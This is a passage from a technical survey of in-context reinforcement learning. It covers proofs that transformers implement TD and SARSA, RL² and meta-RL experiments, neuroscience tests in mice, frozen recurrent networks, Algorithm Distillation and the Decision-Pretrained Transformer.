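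TD did not appear when every task had the same transition probabilities or the same features. Wang, Blaser and colleagues conclude that the tasks have to be "difficult" enough, but they give no measure of difficulty. Other experiments measured thresholds in the number of tasks.

The theorem is much weaker than the experimental results. It covers only a single layer and the average training update. It identifies a set of weights, including those for TD, that training would never leave once it had entered, but it doesn't show that training gets there. A single layer also makes only the first update, starting from $w = 0$. The estimate for the next state is still zero at that point, so the update just averages rewards multiplied by features. TD differs from simpler methods because it uses one estimate to correct another, which begins in the second layer.

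Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, took on deeper networks. Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the average change that training makes to the weights $\theta$, before scaling by the learning rate. They define a loss

$$J(\theta) = \lVert \Delta(\theta) \rVert_1$$

and prove that at the TD weights it goes to zero as the number of layers goes to infinity. Since $J$ can't be negative, the TD weights are a global minimum of it in that limit. This sounds stronger than it is. $J$ measures how hard training pushes on the weights, so it is zero wherever training would come to rest, including at bad solutions. A separate result shows that the TD weights are a good solution: the error in the estimated value is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest value, for $L$ layers. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the 30 layers of their experiments, that is about 4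 percent.

The proofs assume linear attention and identical weights in every layer, most of them zero. They also assume that the input lists every state once, with its exact reward and next-state probabilities, so the network has nothing to infer about the task. With such an input, exact Bayesian inference would give the same values as TD run to convergence. The theorem therefore can't show which of the two a network would learn when the input leaves the task uncertain.

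The experiments are better evidence for claim (b). Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained networks on 20,000 tasks, once with TD in the outer loop and once with Monte Carlo returns. Both sets of networks ended up with the TD weights. The networks trained with Monte Carlo returns had learned to carry out TD, so their inner loop was not just a copy of the outer one.

### More steps, and standard attention

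Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as *chain of thought*. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, from the same group, show how this could replace depth. Their network has one layer of linear attention. At each step it adds a column containing its current $w$ to the context, then reads it back to produce the next $w$. Each step is exactly one batch TD update. After $k$ steps, a standard measure of error $\mathcal{L}$ satisfies, with high probability,

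$$\mathcal{L}(w_k) \le C \left[ \left(1 - \frac{\alpha \mu}{2}\right)^{k} \mathcal{L}(w_0) + \varepsilon_n^2 \right],$$

where $C$ and $\mu$ depend on the task, and $\varepsilon_n^2$ shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with the number of transitions in the context. Extra steps cut the error quickly until it reaches a floor, and only more data can lower the floor. This result uses sampled transitions, so the network no longer needs a full description of the task. But its "thoughts" are vectors in a prescribed format, and it is unclear how much the result says about sentences written by a language model.

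Xie, Chandra and colleagues also prove that the TD weights minimize a training loss of the same kind as $J$, as the number of steps goes to infinity. All the training data in this theorem come from one task under one policy, so it can't show that varied tasks favour TD. With one task, many other weights reach the same minimum, including versions of TD with step sizes tuned to that task. Their experiment, however, used 5,000 tasks with every entry free to change, and the TD pattern appeared.

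In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced linear attention with standard softmax attention. Because softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, the estimate for each state moves by a weighted average of the TD errors, with more weight on similar states. The construction needs two attention heads, one of them followed by a fixed operation that passes each new estimate back to the preceding transition. The error in the estimates shrinks with depth if more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of each state's attention goes to records of visits to that same state. For $\gamma = 0.9$ the threshold is 95 percent, so the network is close to a lookup table and generalizes little from one state to another. This theorem also covers only policy evaluation.

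### A teacher, and tasks that are rich enough

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, moved on to choosing actions. They gave constructions for two algorithms:

- *SARSA* applies the TD update to the values of state-action pairs, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.
- *Actor-critic* methods keep separate weights for the policy, and use the TD error to make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected.

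One block of linear attention can compute either update exactly, but an outside program chooses actions with the updated weights, collects the next stretch of experience, and feeds the weights and experience back to the network. For actor-critic, the program also calculates how each action's probability depends on the policy weights. When Liang and Lai supplied raw features instead of the result of that calculation, the network no longer recovered the exact update.

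They trained the network to copy a teacher. For each example $z$, the training program computes the correct SARSA update $w_{\text{SARSA}}(z)$ and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z \left[ \tfrac{1}{2} \left\lVert \mathrm{TF}_\theta(z) - w_{\text{SARSA}}(z) \right\rVert^2 \right],$$

where $\mathrm{TF}_\theta(z)$ is the network's output. Liang and Lai prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges exponentially fast to weights that carry out SARSA, provided it starts close enough to them. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning.

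The guarantee depends on a *richness* condition on the training tasks. Rewards and features must be bounded, and the quantities that the SARSA update combines must vary in every direction. For the current SARSA weights $w$, for instance, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \tilde{w} \tilde{w}^\top \right] \succeq \kappa I, \qquad \tilde{w} = (1, w),$$

for some $\kappa > 0$, which rules out training data in which some combination of the entries is always zero. Similar conditions apply to features, rewards and TD errors. A final condition prevents mistakes in one part of the network from cancelling mistakes in another.

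Some condition like this is necessary. If every reward in training were zero, the network could handle rewards in any way and still match the teacher, however many tasks there were, and it would go wrong on the first task with a nonzero reward. The condition requires variation in whatever the algorithm has to use, but no minimum number of tasks. With smaller constants such as $\kappa$, the guaranteed convergence is slower and the start has to be closer to the solution. Variety here helps the network identify a rule that a teacher is demonstrating, and the theorem does not establish whether it would also lead a network to discover such a rule by itself.

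Liang and Lai trained the network on 5,000 random tasks with 9 states and 4 actions, giving the relevant weights small random starting values. These were further from the construction than the proof allows, but the learned weights still matched it almost perfectly. The network's returns closely tracked the teacher's on 100 new tasks and also matched them on a cliff-walking task unlike those in training. A network that has learned the SARSA update can transfer like this because the update, unlike a Bayes-adaptive policy, doesn't depend on which tasks were common in training. With softmax attention, however, the network did worse than the teacher.

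### What carries over to ordinary networks

This strongly supports claim (b) for small linear transformers. Researchers read the algorithm from the weights and found the same one across repeated runs and two kinds of outer loop, which is stronger evidence than a match in behaviour.

The support for ordinary networks is much weaker, partly because of the input. In the TD constructions for linear attention, each input column already pairs a state with its discounted successor and the reward between them, while an agent in a realistic environment has to work out these pairings from a stream of observations. Another reason is that a layer of linear attention can only add up products of its inputs, which leaves few alternatives to TD. A full transformer has many more ways to reduce its training loss, including recognizing the training tasks. Researchers examining trained language models have found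 signals resembling TD errors, but the proofs don't predict them.

RL² and its successors learn to choose actions from reward alone, starting from random weights. None of these theorems shows that training a standard transformer this way leads to any particular algorithm for choosing actions. The results for TD need no teacher but cover only policy evaluation, while the guarantees for choosing actions rely on a teacher or an expert to label the data.

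## Experiments: recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning on families of tasks

Only experiments can show what training on reward alone produces in a network that starts from random weights. Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues ran the founding experiments in 2016, on networks with at most a few hundred recurrent units, which is tiny by today's standards. The networks played bandits and small decision processes. People had already designed good algorithms for these tasks, so the networks could be compared with them.

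### RL² against algorithms designed by people

Duan and colleagues used a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a recurrent network whose learned gates control how much of the hidden state each new input overwrites. Their outer loop was *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms, in trials of 10, 100 or 500 pulls. The main rivals were:

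- The Gittins index, which counts the benefit of finding out more about an arm as part of its value.
- *UCB1*, a simpler relative of LinUCB, which adds a larger bonus to an arm's average payout the fewer pulls the arm has had.
- Posterior sampling, with a new draw before each pull.

The comparison favoured the rivals. Duan and colleagues gave the Bayesian methods the true task distribution, and they tuned the adjustable settings of each rival separately for every combination of arms and pulls. These are the average total rewards on 1,000 test bandits for some of the combinations:

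| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Posterior sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 5 arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned 78.7 against 78.3 for the Gittins index. A trained network can beat the index in a game of fixed length, because the index is optimal only for an endless game with discounted rewards, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. But totals vary a lot from one bandit to the next, and over 1,000 bandits a lead of 0.4 could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that the network did about as well as the best of the other algorithms on short and medium trials.

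The largest gap between RL² and the Gittins index appeared with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where RL² averaged a reward of 0.88 per pull and the Gittins index averaged 0.93. The best of 50 arms gives about 0.98 per pull on average. Either a GRU of this size couldn't keep track of 50 arms, or it could but the outer loop hadn't found the right weights.

To find out whether the architecture or the outer loop was the limitation, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train the same architecture to copy the choices that the Gittins index makes on bandit problems. On test bandits, the resulting network did as well as the Gittins index, so suitable weights existed but the outer loop had not found them.

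Copying the expert is easier than learning from reward, because the records contain the expert's choice at each of the 500 pulls, while a network trained on reward has to learn from noisy rewards which early pulls were worth making. Duan and colleagues also discounted future rewards by 1 percent per pull during training, so a reward 300 pulls away counted for only about 5 percent of its value. This discounting may have discouraged the long search needed with 50 arms.

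RL² concluded that the outer loop was the bottleneck. If so, a poor score after reward training is weak evidence about what a recurrent network could do with better weights. But the copying experiment doesn't show that reward training would ever find those weights. The experiment needed an expert that already had a good learning strategy, and RL² was meant to work without one.

### Longer tasks and visual mazes

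Because bandits have no states to track, Duan and colleagues also trained RL² on random Markov decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions. The transition probabilities and average rewards differed from task to task, and each episode lasted 10 steps. The rivals included posterior sampling, an "optimistic" variant of it, and algorithms that add bonuses for rarely tried actions. This table compares the total reward of RL² with that of whichever rival did best:

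| Episodes per trial | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival | 150.2 | 427.8 | 930.7 | 1,449.2 | 1,973.9 |
| RL² | 156.2 | 445.7 | 936.1 | 1,428.8 | 1,913.7 |

RL² was 4 percent ahead at 10 episodes and 3 percent behind at 100. A trial of 10 episodes has only 100 steps, while a full description of the task needs 50 average rewards and 450 independent transition probabilities. No algorithm can estimate all 500 values from 100 steps, so a good agent has to settle early for a decent plan. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well because training optimized it for that situation, whereas its rivals explored too long for such a short trial. Longer trials leave more time to benefit from exploration, and they give the outer loop a harder problem to solve.

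In the maze experiment, the network received colour images instead of a description of the state. It was trained on 1,000 small mazes and tested on 1,000 others. Among successful episodes, the agent took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7 percent of mazes, the second episode took no more steps than the first. On larger mazes than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8, and the second episode took no more steps than the first in 71.4 percent of mazes.

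So the agent was using what it had found out, though not reliably. In some mazes, it searched again in the second episode as if it had never found the target. It had trained only on trials of two episodes, and it stopped improving after the second. When Duan and colleagues let it continue for three more episodes in the same small maze, it became slightly slower, taking 43.9 steps by the fifth. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly with the random starting weights. In later work, an RL² agent failed outright when it faced bandits from a shifted distribution.

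### Task families with a pattern to exploit

The bandits and decision processes in RL² had little structure for an agent to learn in advance. Wang and colleagues were more interested in task families with a regularity that a general-purpose algorithm would miss. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), another gated recurrent design, and trained it with an actor-critic method.

In one family of tasks, the two arms of a bandit gave rewards with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, so pulling either arm gave information about both. Networks trained on these bandits did about as well as the Gittins index on new bandits of the same kind, and better than networks trained on independent arms. But they did worse than those networks when the arms were independent.

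Training on a narrow set of related pairs sometimes transferred well. Networks trained only on the odds 0.9 and 0.1 also did well when $p$ could take any value between 0 and 1. They didn't need to learn anything new for the other odds, because the optimal policy is to pull the arm with more evidence in its favour, whatever the value of $p$.

Networks trained on the odds 0.6 and 0.4 transferred poorly, even though the same policy was optimal for those odds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training problem may have been too hard to solve properly. With odds so close together, a good choice earns only slightly more than a bad one, which gives the outer loop a weak signal. As in RL², the difficulty seems to be finding the policy.

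Another of their bandits tested whether a network would give up reward to gain information. It had eleven arms and lasted five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount showed which arm gave 5. On average, pulling the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times earns 20.55, while trying the ordinary arms one after another and staying with the best one if it is found earns 11.

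Posterior sampling never pulls the eleventh arm, because that arm is not the best one in any task. The trained network pulled it once and then went straight to the arm that paid 5. This behaviour distinguishes the Bayes-adaptive policy from posterior sampling, and the network learned it by training on reward alone.

### The two-step task

A *model-free* method of reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when reward follows them, without representing why. A *model-based* method learns which states each action leads to and uses this to plan. Wang and colleagues trained their network with a model-free method and asked whether its inner loop behaved like a model-based one. If it did, the network might contain a planner, which would bear directly on claim (c).

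They borrowed the *two-step task*, which neuroscientists use to tell the two kinds of learning apart in people and animals. Each trial starts with a choice between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. Action $a_1$ leads to state $S_2$ with probability 0.75 and to $S_3$ otherwise, and $a_2$ has the opposite probabilities. One of these states gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the state with the higher probability changes from trial to trial.

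Rounds with a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the agent chooses $a_1$, reaches $S_3$ through a rare transition, and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat $a_1$, because reward followed it. A model-based learner switches to $a_2$, because that action usually leads to $S_3$. If $S_3$ is the better state, switching raises the chance of reward from 0.30 to 0.70. Researchers measure how often the agent repeats its first choice after each combination of reward or no reward and common or rare transition. Model-free learners mainly respond to the reward, while for model-based learners the effect of the reward depends on the transition.

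The task has to make planning worthwhile, though. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed that a planner earned no more than a model-free learner in the original version. Wang and colleagues used a version designed to give planning an advantage, and their network's choices followed the model-based pattern perfectly.

This shows that the inner loop can differ from the outer loop that produced it, but not that the network planned. The transition probabilities stayed the same throughout training, so a fixed rule could produce the same choices: after a reward in $S_2$ or no reward in $S_3$, choose $a_1$, and otherwise choose $a_2$. An agent following this rule switches actions after a rewarded rare transition and repeats its action after a rewarded common one, as a planner would. The rule requires memory of only the last round and no look-ahead.

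Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had warned in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that model-free strategies can look model-based in this task. The usual test assumes that a model-free learner values actions based only on the current state. A network with memory can also base those values on recent events, in which case the test no longer distinguishes model-free from model-based learning. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked this way.

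*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a stricter version of the test, in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, an agent that follows a fixed rule from outcomes to actions starts choosing the wrong action, while an agent that plans and tracks the transitions can adjust.

Wang and colleagues thought that more varied training might favour real planning. They cited earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a method of planning backwards from the goal. That result fits the idea that a fixed rule becomes less useful as tasks vary more, but they didn't test this idea in their own experiments.

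### The prefrontal cortex hypothesis

The two-step task came from neuroscience, and DeepMind's researchers soon applied their results to the brain. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018) proposed that the brain contains the same two learning loops.

On the standard account, the chemical messenger dopamine carries a *reward prediction error*. This signal is much like the TD error, and it strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. Two sets of findings fit this account badly. First, activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, looks like a separate reinforcement learning algorithm, with neurons that track recent choices, rewards and values. Second, dopamine signals reflect knowledge of how a task works, which simple model-free learning shouldn't produce.

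One proposal is that dopamine drives a slow outer loop of learning, which changes the connections of a recurrent network made up of the prefrontal cortex and the regions it connects with. After experience with many related tasks, the network's activity would carry out a faster inner loop of learning. Dopamine signals would then reflect the structure of a task because the network supplies the reward predictions that go into them.

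Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested the idea in six simulations, using LSTM networks with frozen weights. Three of them give a good sense of the evidence:

- **Changing odds.** People learn faster from each outcome when the odds in a bandit change often. The trained network did the same, and about 37 percent of its units tracked how changeable the odds were. The outer loop's learning rate, by contrast, was fixed at 0.00005.
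- **New objects.** In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After practice with many pairs, the monkeys needed only one look under an object to choose correctly from then on. Networks given pairs of pictures reached the same performance, but only in 14 of 50 training runs.
- **Dopamine and task structure.** In the two-step task, the prediction errors of a trained network closely matched those of a model-based algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one.

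The changing odds also gave some evidence on claim (b). In 2016, Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner learning rule to the network's choices in a similar bandit. This rule moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of each prediction error. The fit improved when the fraction could differ between stable and changeable periods, and improved again when the model allowed for occasional unexplained choices. Wang and colleagues concluded that the network was not using exactly this rule, but they did not identify the algorithm it was using.

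As evidence about brains, the simulations have an obvious weakness. They reproduced the general pattern of results that were already known, and other theories can reproduce some of them too. One simulation makes the problem plain. In rats, blocking dopamine when a lever delivers food makes the animals choose that lever less. The standard explanation is a change in connections. Wang and Kurth-Nelson obtained the same shift with frozen weights, by altering a prediction error that the network received as an input. The behaviour fits both explanations, so only an experiment that interferes with one loop at a time could decide between them. (The paper also became the subject of a forum dispute in 2020 over whether such a learner is an inner optimizer.)

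### Tests in mice

In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues had mice choose between two water spouts. One spout was more likely to be filled, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 choices. Over weeks of training, the mice became better at following the changes. Hattori and colleagues treat that slow improvement as the outer loop and the choice-by-choice adjustment as the inner loop.

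They focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, and interfered with it in two ways. In one, they used a light-activated protein to block a molecular step that neurons need to strengthen their connections, while leaving existing connections intact. In the other, they briefly silenced the whole area.

Hattori and colleagues blocked the strengthening of connections in five mice throughout 30 training sessions. These mice learned to use past rewards more slowly than five control mice. The same treatment had no detectable effect on five mice that were already experts. Silencing the area in experts, however, removed most of the influence of recent rewards on their choices in the silenced rounds. The slow improvement therefore depended on changes in connections, while the fast adjustment to recent rewards depended on activity and could continue without those changes.

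This is about as close as anyone can come to running the frozen-weights test in an animal, but it has limits that a computer simulation doesn't. The treatment blocks only one form of plasticity, so other changes in connections may have helped the expert mice adjust. With five expert mice, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Silencing an area shows that behaviour depends on it, but the learning could take place elsewhere, with only its results passing through that area.

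The experiment also provides little evidence about learning to handle many kinds of task, because the mice practised only one, in which the better side kept changing. They had to learn only one kind of adjustment. Hattori and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same task, changing the weights only between sessions. An unchosen spout becomes more likely to be full as time passes, and the networks, unlike the mice, learned to exploit this by alternating.

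Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity rather than dopamine, so they did not test dopamine's proposed role. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, manipulated dopamine directly in a two-step task for mice. Rewards strongly influenced the animals' later choices, and dopamine signals reflected the structure of the task, as the prefrontal hypothesis predicts. But neither activating nor inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome changed what the mice did next.

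That counts against the idea that dopamine signals reward to the fast learner, which was one option in the 2018 paper. It doesn't refute the whole hypothesis, because the network could detect the reward through the senses, for instance by taste. The model that Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used to reproduce their data is a larger challenge. In it, the cortex learns to track the hidden state of the task by predicting what the animal will observe, and the basal ganglia learn values from prediction errors. A fast inner loop in the cortex might therefore come from training on prediction, without dopamine shaping it.

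### Memory from random weights

All this work assumes that the outer loop has to shape the recurrent connections. In October 2026, Wang, He and Jin (2026) questioned that assumption in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*. They gave the recurrent units random weights, froze them before training began, and trained only the layers around them. (In the frozen-weights test, by contrast, the freezing comes after training.)

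This can work because even a random recurrent network mixes each input into its hidden state, where its trace fades over the following steps. As long as different histories leave different traces, the trained layers can learn to extract the information the task requires. Researchers call this approach *reservoir computing*.

Wang, He and Jin compared frozen and trained versions of two designs. One was the GRU. The other was the *linear recurrent unit* (LRU), in which each number in the hidden state shrinks and rotates by a fixed factor at every step before the new input is added. The table gives the frozen agent's average score as a percentage of the trained agent's:

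| Tasks | GRU | LRU |
|---|---|---|
| 18 memory tasks from the POPGym benchmark | 89 | 101 |
| Simulated robots with positions or speeds hidden | 92 | 95 |
| Four partly hidden games played from images | 95 | 111 |

Training extended the LRU's memory. When the agent had to recall a single cue after a delay, the trained LRU was perfect at delays of up to 512 steps and the frozen LRU at delays of up to 256. The trained and frozen GRUs were both perfect only up to 128. Also freezing the layers between the recurrent units lowered the LRU's average score on the POPGym tasks from 0.464 to 0.392.

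RL² may depend less on trained memory than its designers supposed. In a bandit, the agent needs a count of rewarded and unrewarded pulls for each arm, and slowly fading traces of past actions and rewards can approximate that count without training. Training might then contribute mainly the rule for choosing an arm based on the count. The agent would still pass the frozen-weights test and would still have learned how to explore, but most of that learning would be outside the recurrent weights.

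The experiments don't establish this for families of tasks, because they tested whether agents could remember what they had observed, not whether they could work out from rewards which of many tasks they were in. The evidence on counting, which bandits require, is mixed. The frozen agents ended up close to the trained ones on a game that involves counting, but Wang, He and Jin cite earlier work in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at several counting tasks. The results still matter for studying what a trained agent has learned. If a random network already holds something like a tally, finding one in a trained network's hidden state doesn't show that training put it there, so such studies need to include an untrained network for comparison.

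## Experiments: transformers trained on records of learning or on optimal actions

When Duan and colleagues trained a recurrent network to copy the Gittins index, it learned a strategy for large bandit problems that training on reward had not produced. Copying can work for any algorithm whose choices someone has recorded. Since 2022, researchers have used it to train transformers on data collected in advance, freezing the weights before the transformer takes its first action in an environment.

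### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each of $N$ tasks, starting from scratch every time. They saved everything that happened, from the first random moves to the final skilled play, and called each such record a *learning history*. They then trained a transformer to predict every action in these histories from what came before it, by minimizing

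$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\left( a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)} \right).$$

Here $o_t^{(n)}$ is the observation at step $t$ in task $n$, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ contains all earlier observations, actions and rewards.

The network is trained only to imitate, and the loss contains no term for return. It learns to improve because the training data keep the source agent's episodes in order. Suppose the source agent is searching for a hidden goal. In its 50th episode it wanders, and by its 200th it walks almost straight there. From several recent episodes, the network can infer how well the agent was playing and where it found reward. The next action comes from a slightly better policy than the ones in those episodes, so the network predicts it more accurately by accounting for the improvement than by repeating the old policy. At test time, the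 network's own actions enter the context, it predicts slightly better ones, and the process repeats.

Laskin and colleagues tested this in environments where the agent can't see its goal:

- **Dark Room** is a 9-by-9 grid. The agent knows only its own coordinates and receives 1 for every step on the goal cell, in episodes of 20 steps. A harder version has a 17-by-17 grid and pays only once.
- **Dark Key-to-Door** requires the agent to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be in any of 81 cells, which gives $81^2 = 6{,}561$ possible tasks. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them.
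- **Watermaze** is a three-dimensional arena with a hidden platform. The agent works from camera images and can use coloured patterns on the walls as landmarks. The platform can be anywhere, so the number of tasks is infinite.

The transformer started from an empty context and improved from episode to episode in every environment, with its weights frozen. In the grid environments it matched the final performance of an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13 percent of RL²'s performance.

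The most informative control used the same architecture and an equally long context, but its data came only from fully trained agents. Those agents already knew where to go, so the data contained no examples of what to do without that knowledge. The control's performance stayed flat or fell in Dark Room, its harder version and Watermaze. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where random starting positions sometimes put the agent beside the first goal. For a network trained by imitation, many tasks and a long context were not enough to produce an inner loop.

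Laskin and colleagues also filled the context with episodes from a partly trained agent before testing. The control kept performing at about that agent's level, while the network trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

The context also has to be long enough to show the policy changing. Learning began to appear when the context covered about one episode, but near-optimal learning needed two to four. Earlier transformers trained on many tasks, such as Gato, had contexts much shorter than an episode, which Laskin and colleagues think is why nobody had observed this kind of learning in them.

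### Why the transformer learned faster than its source

The transformer needed far less experience on a new task than the algorithm it had imitated, although the source algorithm eventually reached slightly higher performance. Laskin and colleagues attribute the speed to how they recorded the data. On the grids, the source was an actor-critic algorithm that ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel and learned from their pooled experience, but the dataset stored each copy's history separately. Each history therefore shows one agent improving as fast as the experience of 100 allowed, and the transformer learns to improve at that pace from its own experience alone.

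The researchers got the same effect with only one copy of the agent per task. They trained an agent for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks and kept every tenth episode, which left histories of 200 episodes. A transformer trained on these shortened histories again learned much faster than the source agent.

A faster record can't fully explain why the transformer learns faster than the source algorithm, since the record doesn't contain the location of a new goal. The source algorithm starts each task with no knowledge and changes its weights in small steps. The transformer has learned from many tasks what a goal looks like in the data, so it may need only one rewarded visit to return to the goal. If so, its procedure is quite different from the source's gradient updates. The experiments don't show which procedure it uses, because they measured returns, and many procedures could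 produce the same rising curve.

### The shifted bandit

One experiment compared Algorithm Distillation with RL² on unfamiliar bandit tasks, each with ten arms and 100 pulls. The reward lay under odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time during training and under even-numbered arms 95 percent of the time during testing. The learning histories used to train Algorithm Distillation came from an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm.

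Both agents learned new bandits reliably when the odds were the same as in training. On the shifted bandits, RL² failed, while the distilled transformer did nearly as well as UCB itself. Moeini and colleagues call the transformer's result the first remarkable demonstration of generalization outside the training distribution in in-context reinforcement learning. Replacing the recurrent network in RL² with a transformer generally didn't help.

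The outer loop rarely rewarded RL² for searching among the even-numbered arms, so it may never have learned to do so properly. This is a likelier explanation for its failure than that it had learned the best policy for odd-numbered arms. Suppose that one arm always gives a reward and the other nine never do, and that the good arm has an even number in 1 training task out of 20. The Bayes-adaptive policy would try the five odd arms first and then the even ones, wasting at most nine of its 100 pulls. An agent that had fully learned this policy would therefore cope well with the shift.

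UCB, by contrast, gives rarely tried arms the same bonus whether their numbers are odd or even, so every history that the transformer imitated included pulls of even arms. The transformer's success shows that imitation can preserve a general rule, in this case one supplied by UCB's designers, even when the training tasks would reward a narrower one.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did without learning histories and gave the transformer the right answers instead. For each training example, the program samples a task, collects a set $D$ of transitions from it, for instance by acting at random, and chooses a query state $s$. It also supplies the optimal action $a^*$ for that state. The network receives $s$ and the first $j$ transitions, $D_j$, and training minimizes

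$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{j} -\log P_\theta\left( a^* \mid s, D_j \right) \right].$$

The result is the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer*, or DPT. If data from a new task is already available, DPT takes the action with the highest predicted probability. Otherwise it starts with an empty context, samples each action from its predicted probabilities, and adds the results to the context after every episode.

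On new five-armed bandits, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 pulls, even when the amount of noise in the payouts differed from training. Lee and colleagues also trained DPT on 80 goals in a 10-by-10 Dark Room and tested it on the other 20. When the context held random play with an average return of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. If the random play had reached the goal, DPT took a direct path there. Starting with no data, DPT found goals faster than Algorithm Distillation and finished with higher returns than RL², which had been trained to adapt within four episodes.

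DPT explores even though it was not explicitly trained to. When the context is empty, many goals are possible, so the model spreads probability over several actions, and sampling sends the agent in different directions. As the context fills, the probability concentrates on fewer actions.

Like the failed control in Laskin and colleagues' experiments, DPT learned to predict expert actions over many tasks. But its contexts contained the kind of experience an agent has before it knows the task, whereas the control's contained expert play. So a network can learn to adapt without seeing a complete learning process, if its training data pair uninformed experience with better actions.

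### Why the ideal solution is posterior sampling

Ortega and colleagues had shown that imitating an informed expert leads to posterior sampling, and DPT applies the same principle. Let $b(M)$ be the belief state after the transitions in $D$, and let $\pi^*_M$ be the optimal policy for task $M$. The prediction with the lowest loss is

$$P(a \mid s, D) = \sum_M b(M)\, \pi^*_M(a \mid s).$$

Sampling an action from this mixture is equivalent to drawing a task from the belief state and taking that task's optimal action, which in a bandit is Thompson sampling.

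Longer episodes create a complication because posterior sampling draws one task and follows its policy for the whole episode. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a corridor and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. If the agent draws a new task at every step, it moves back and forth. To avoid this in their proof, Lee and colleagues also give the network the states and actions so far in the current episode. In training, the actions in this extra input are optimal, so after a step left the network predicts as if the goal were on the left, and the agent continues that way. With this addition, they prove that DPT produces every sequence of states and actions with the same probability as posterior sampling does. Their experiments on tasks longer than one step left out the extra input, so DPT only approximated posterior sampling in those experiments.

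The proof also assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly, and that the actions in $D$ depend only on earlier events in the task. Data from an expert who knows the task break the second assumption, because the expert's choices reveal information about the task. When Lee and colleagues added expert play to the training contexts, the network's behaviour on existing data became more like that of a cautious algorithm that favours arms with strong and plentiful evidence.

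When the conditions hold, it doesn't matter which algorithm collected the contexts, provided the possible contexts are the same. DPT can therefore outperform the algorithm that collected its data. Lee and colleagues showed this on the kind of linear bandit LinUCB was designed for. Thompson sampling had collected the contexts without using the linear structure, but the trained transformer did nearly as well as LinUCB, which is given the features.

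They also bound DPT's expected regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, in tasks with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

$$C\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{A K},$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio between a task's probability in testing and its probability in training. If a twentieth of the training tasks in the shifted bandit had their reward under even arms, $C$ would be 19 there. For a test task that never occurs in training, no finite $C$ exists and the guarantee disappears.

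Even an ideal DPT has the weakness of posterior sampling, so it would never pull the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit. In 2026, researchers tested whether trained networks match posterior sampling by comparing them with exact solutions. Other researchers have identified a mechanism inside such a transformer.

### Histories made from noise

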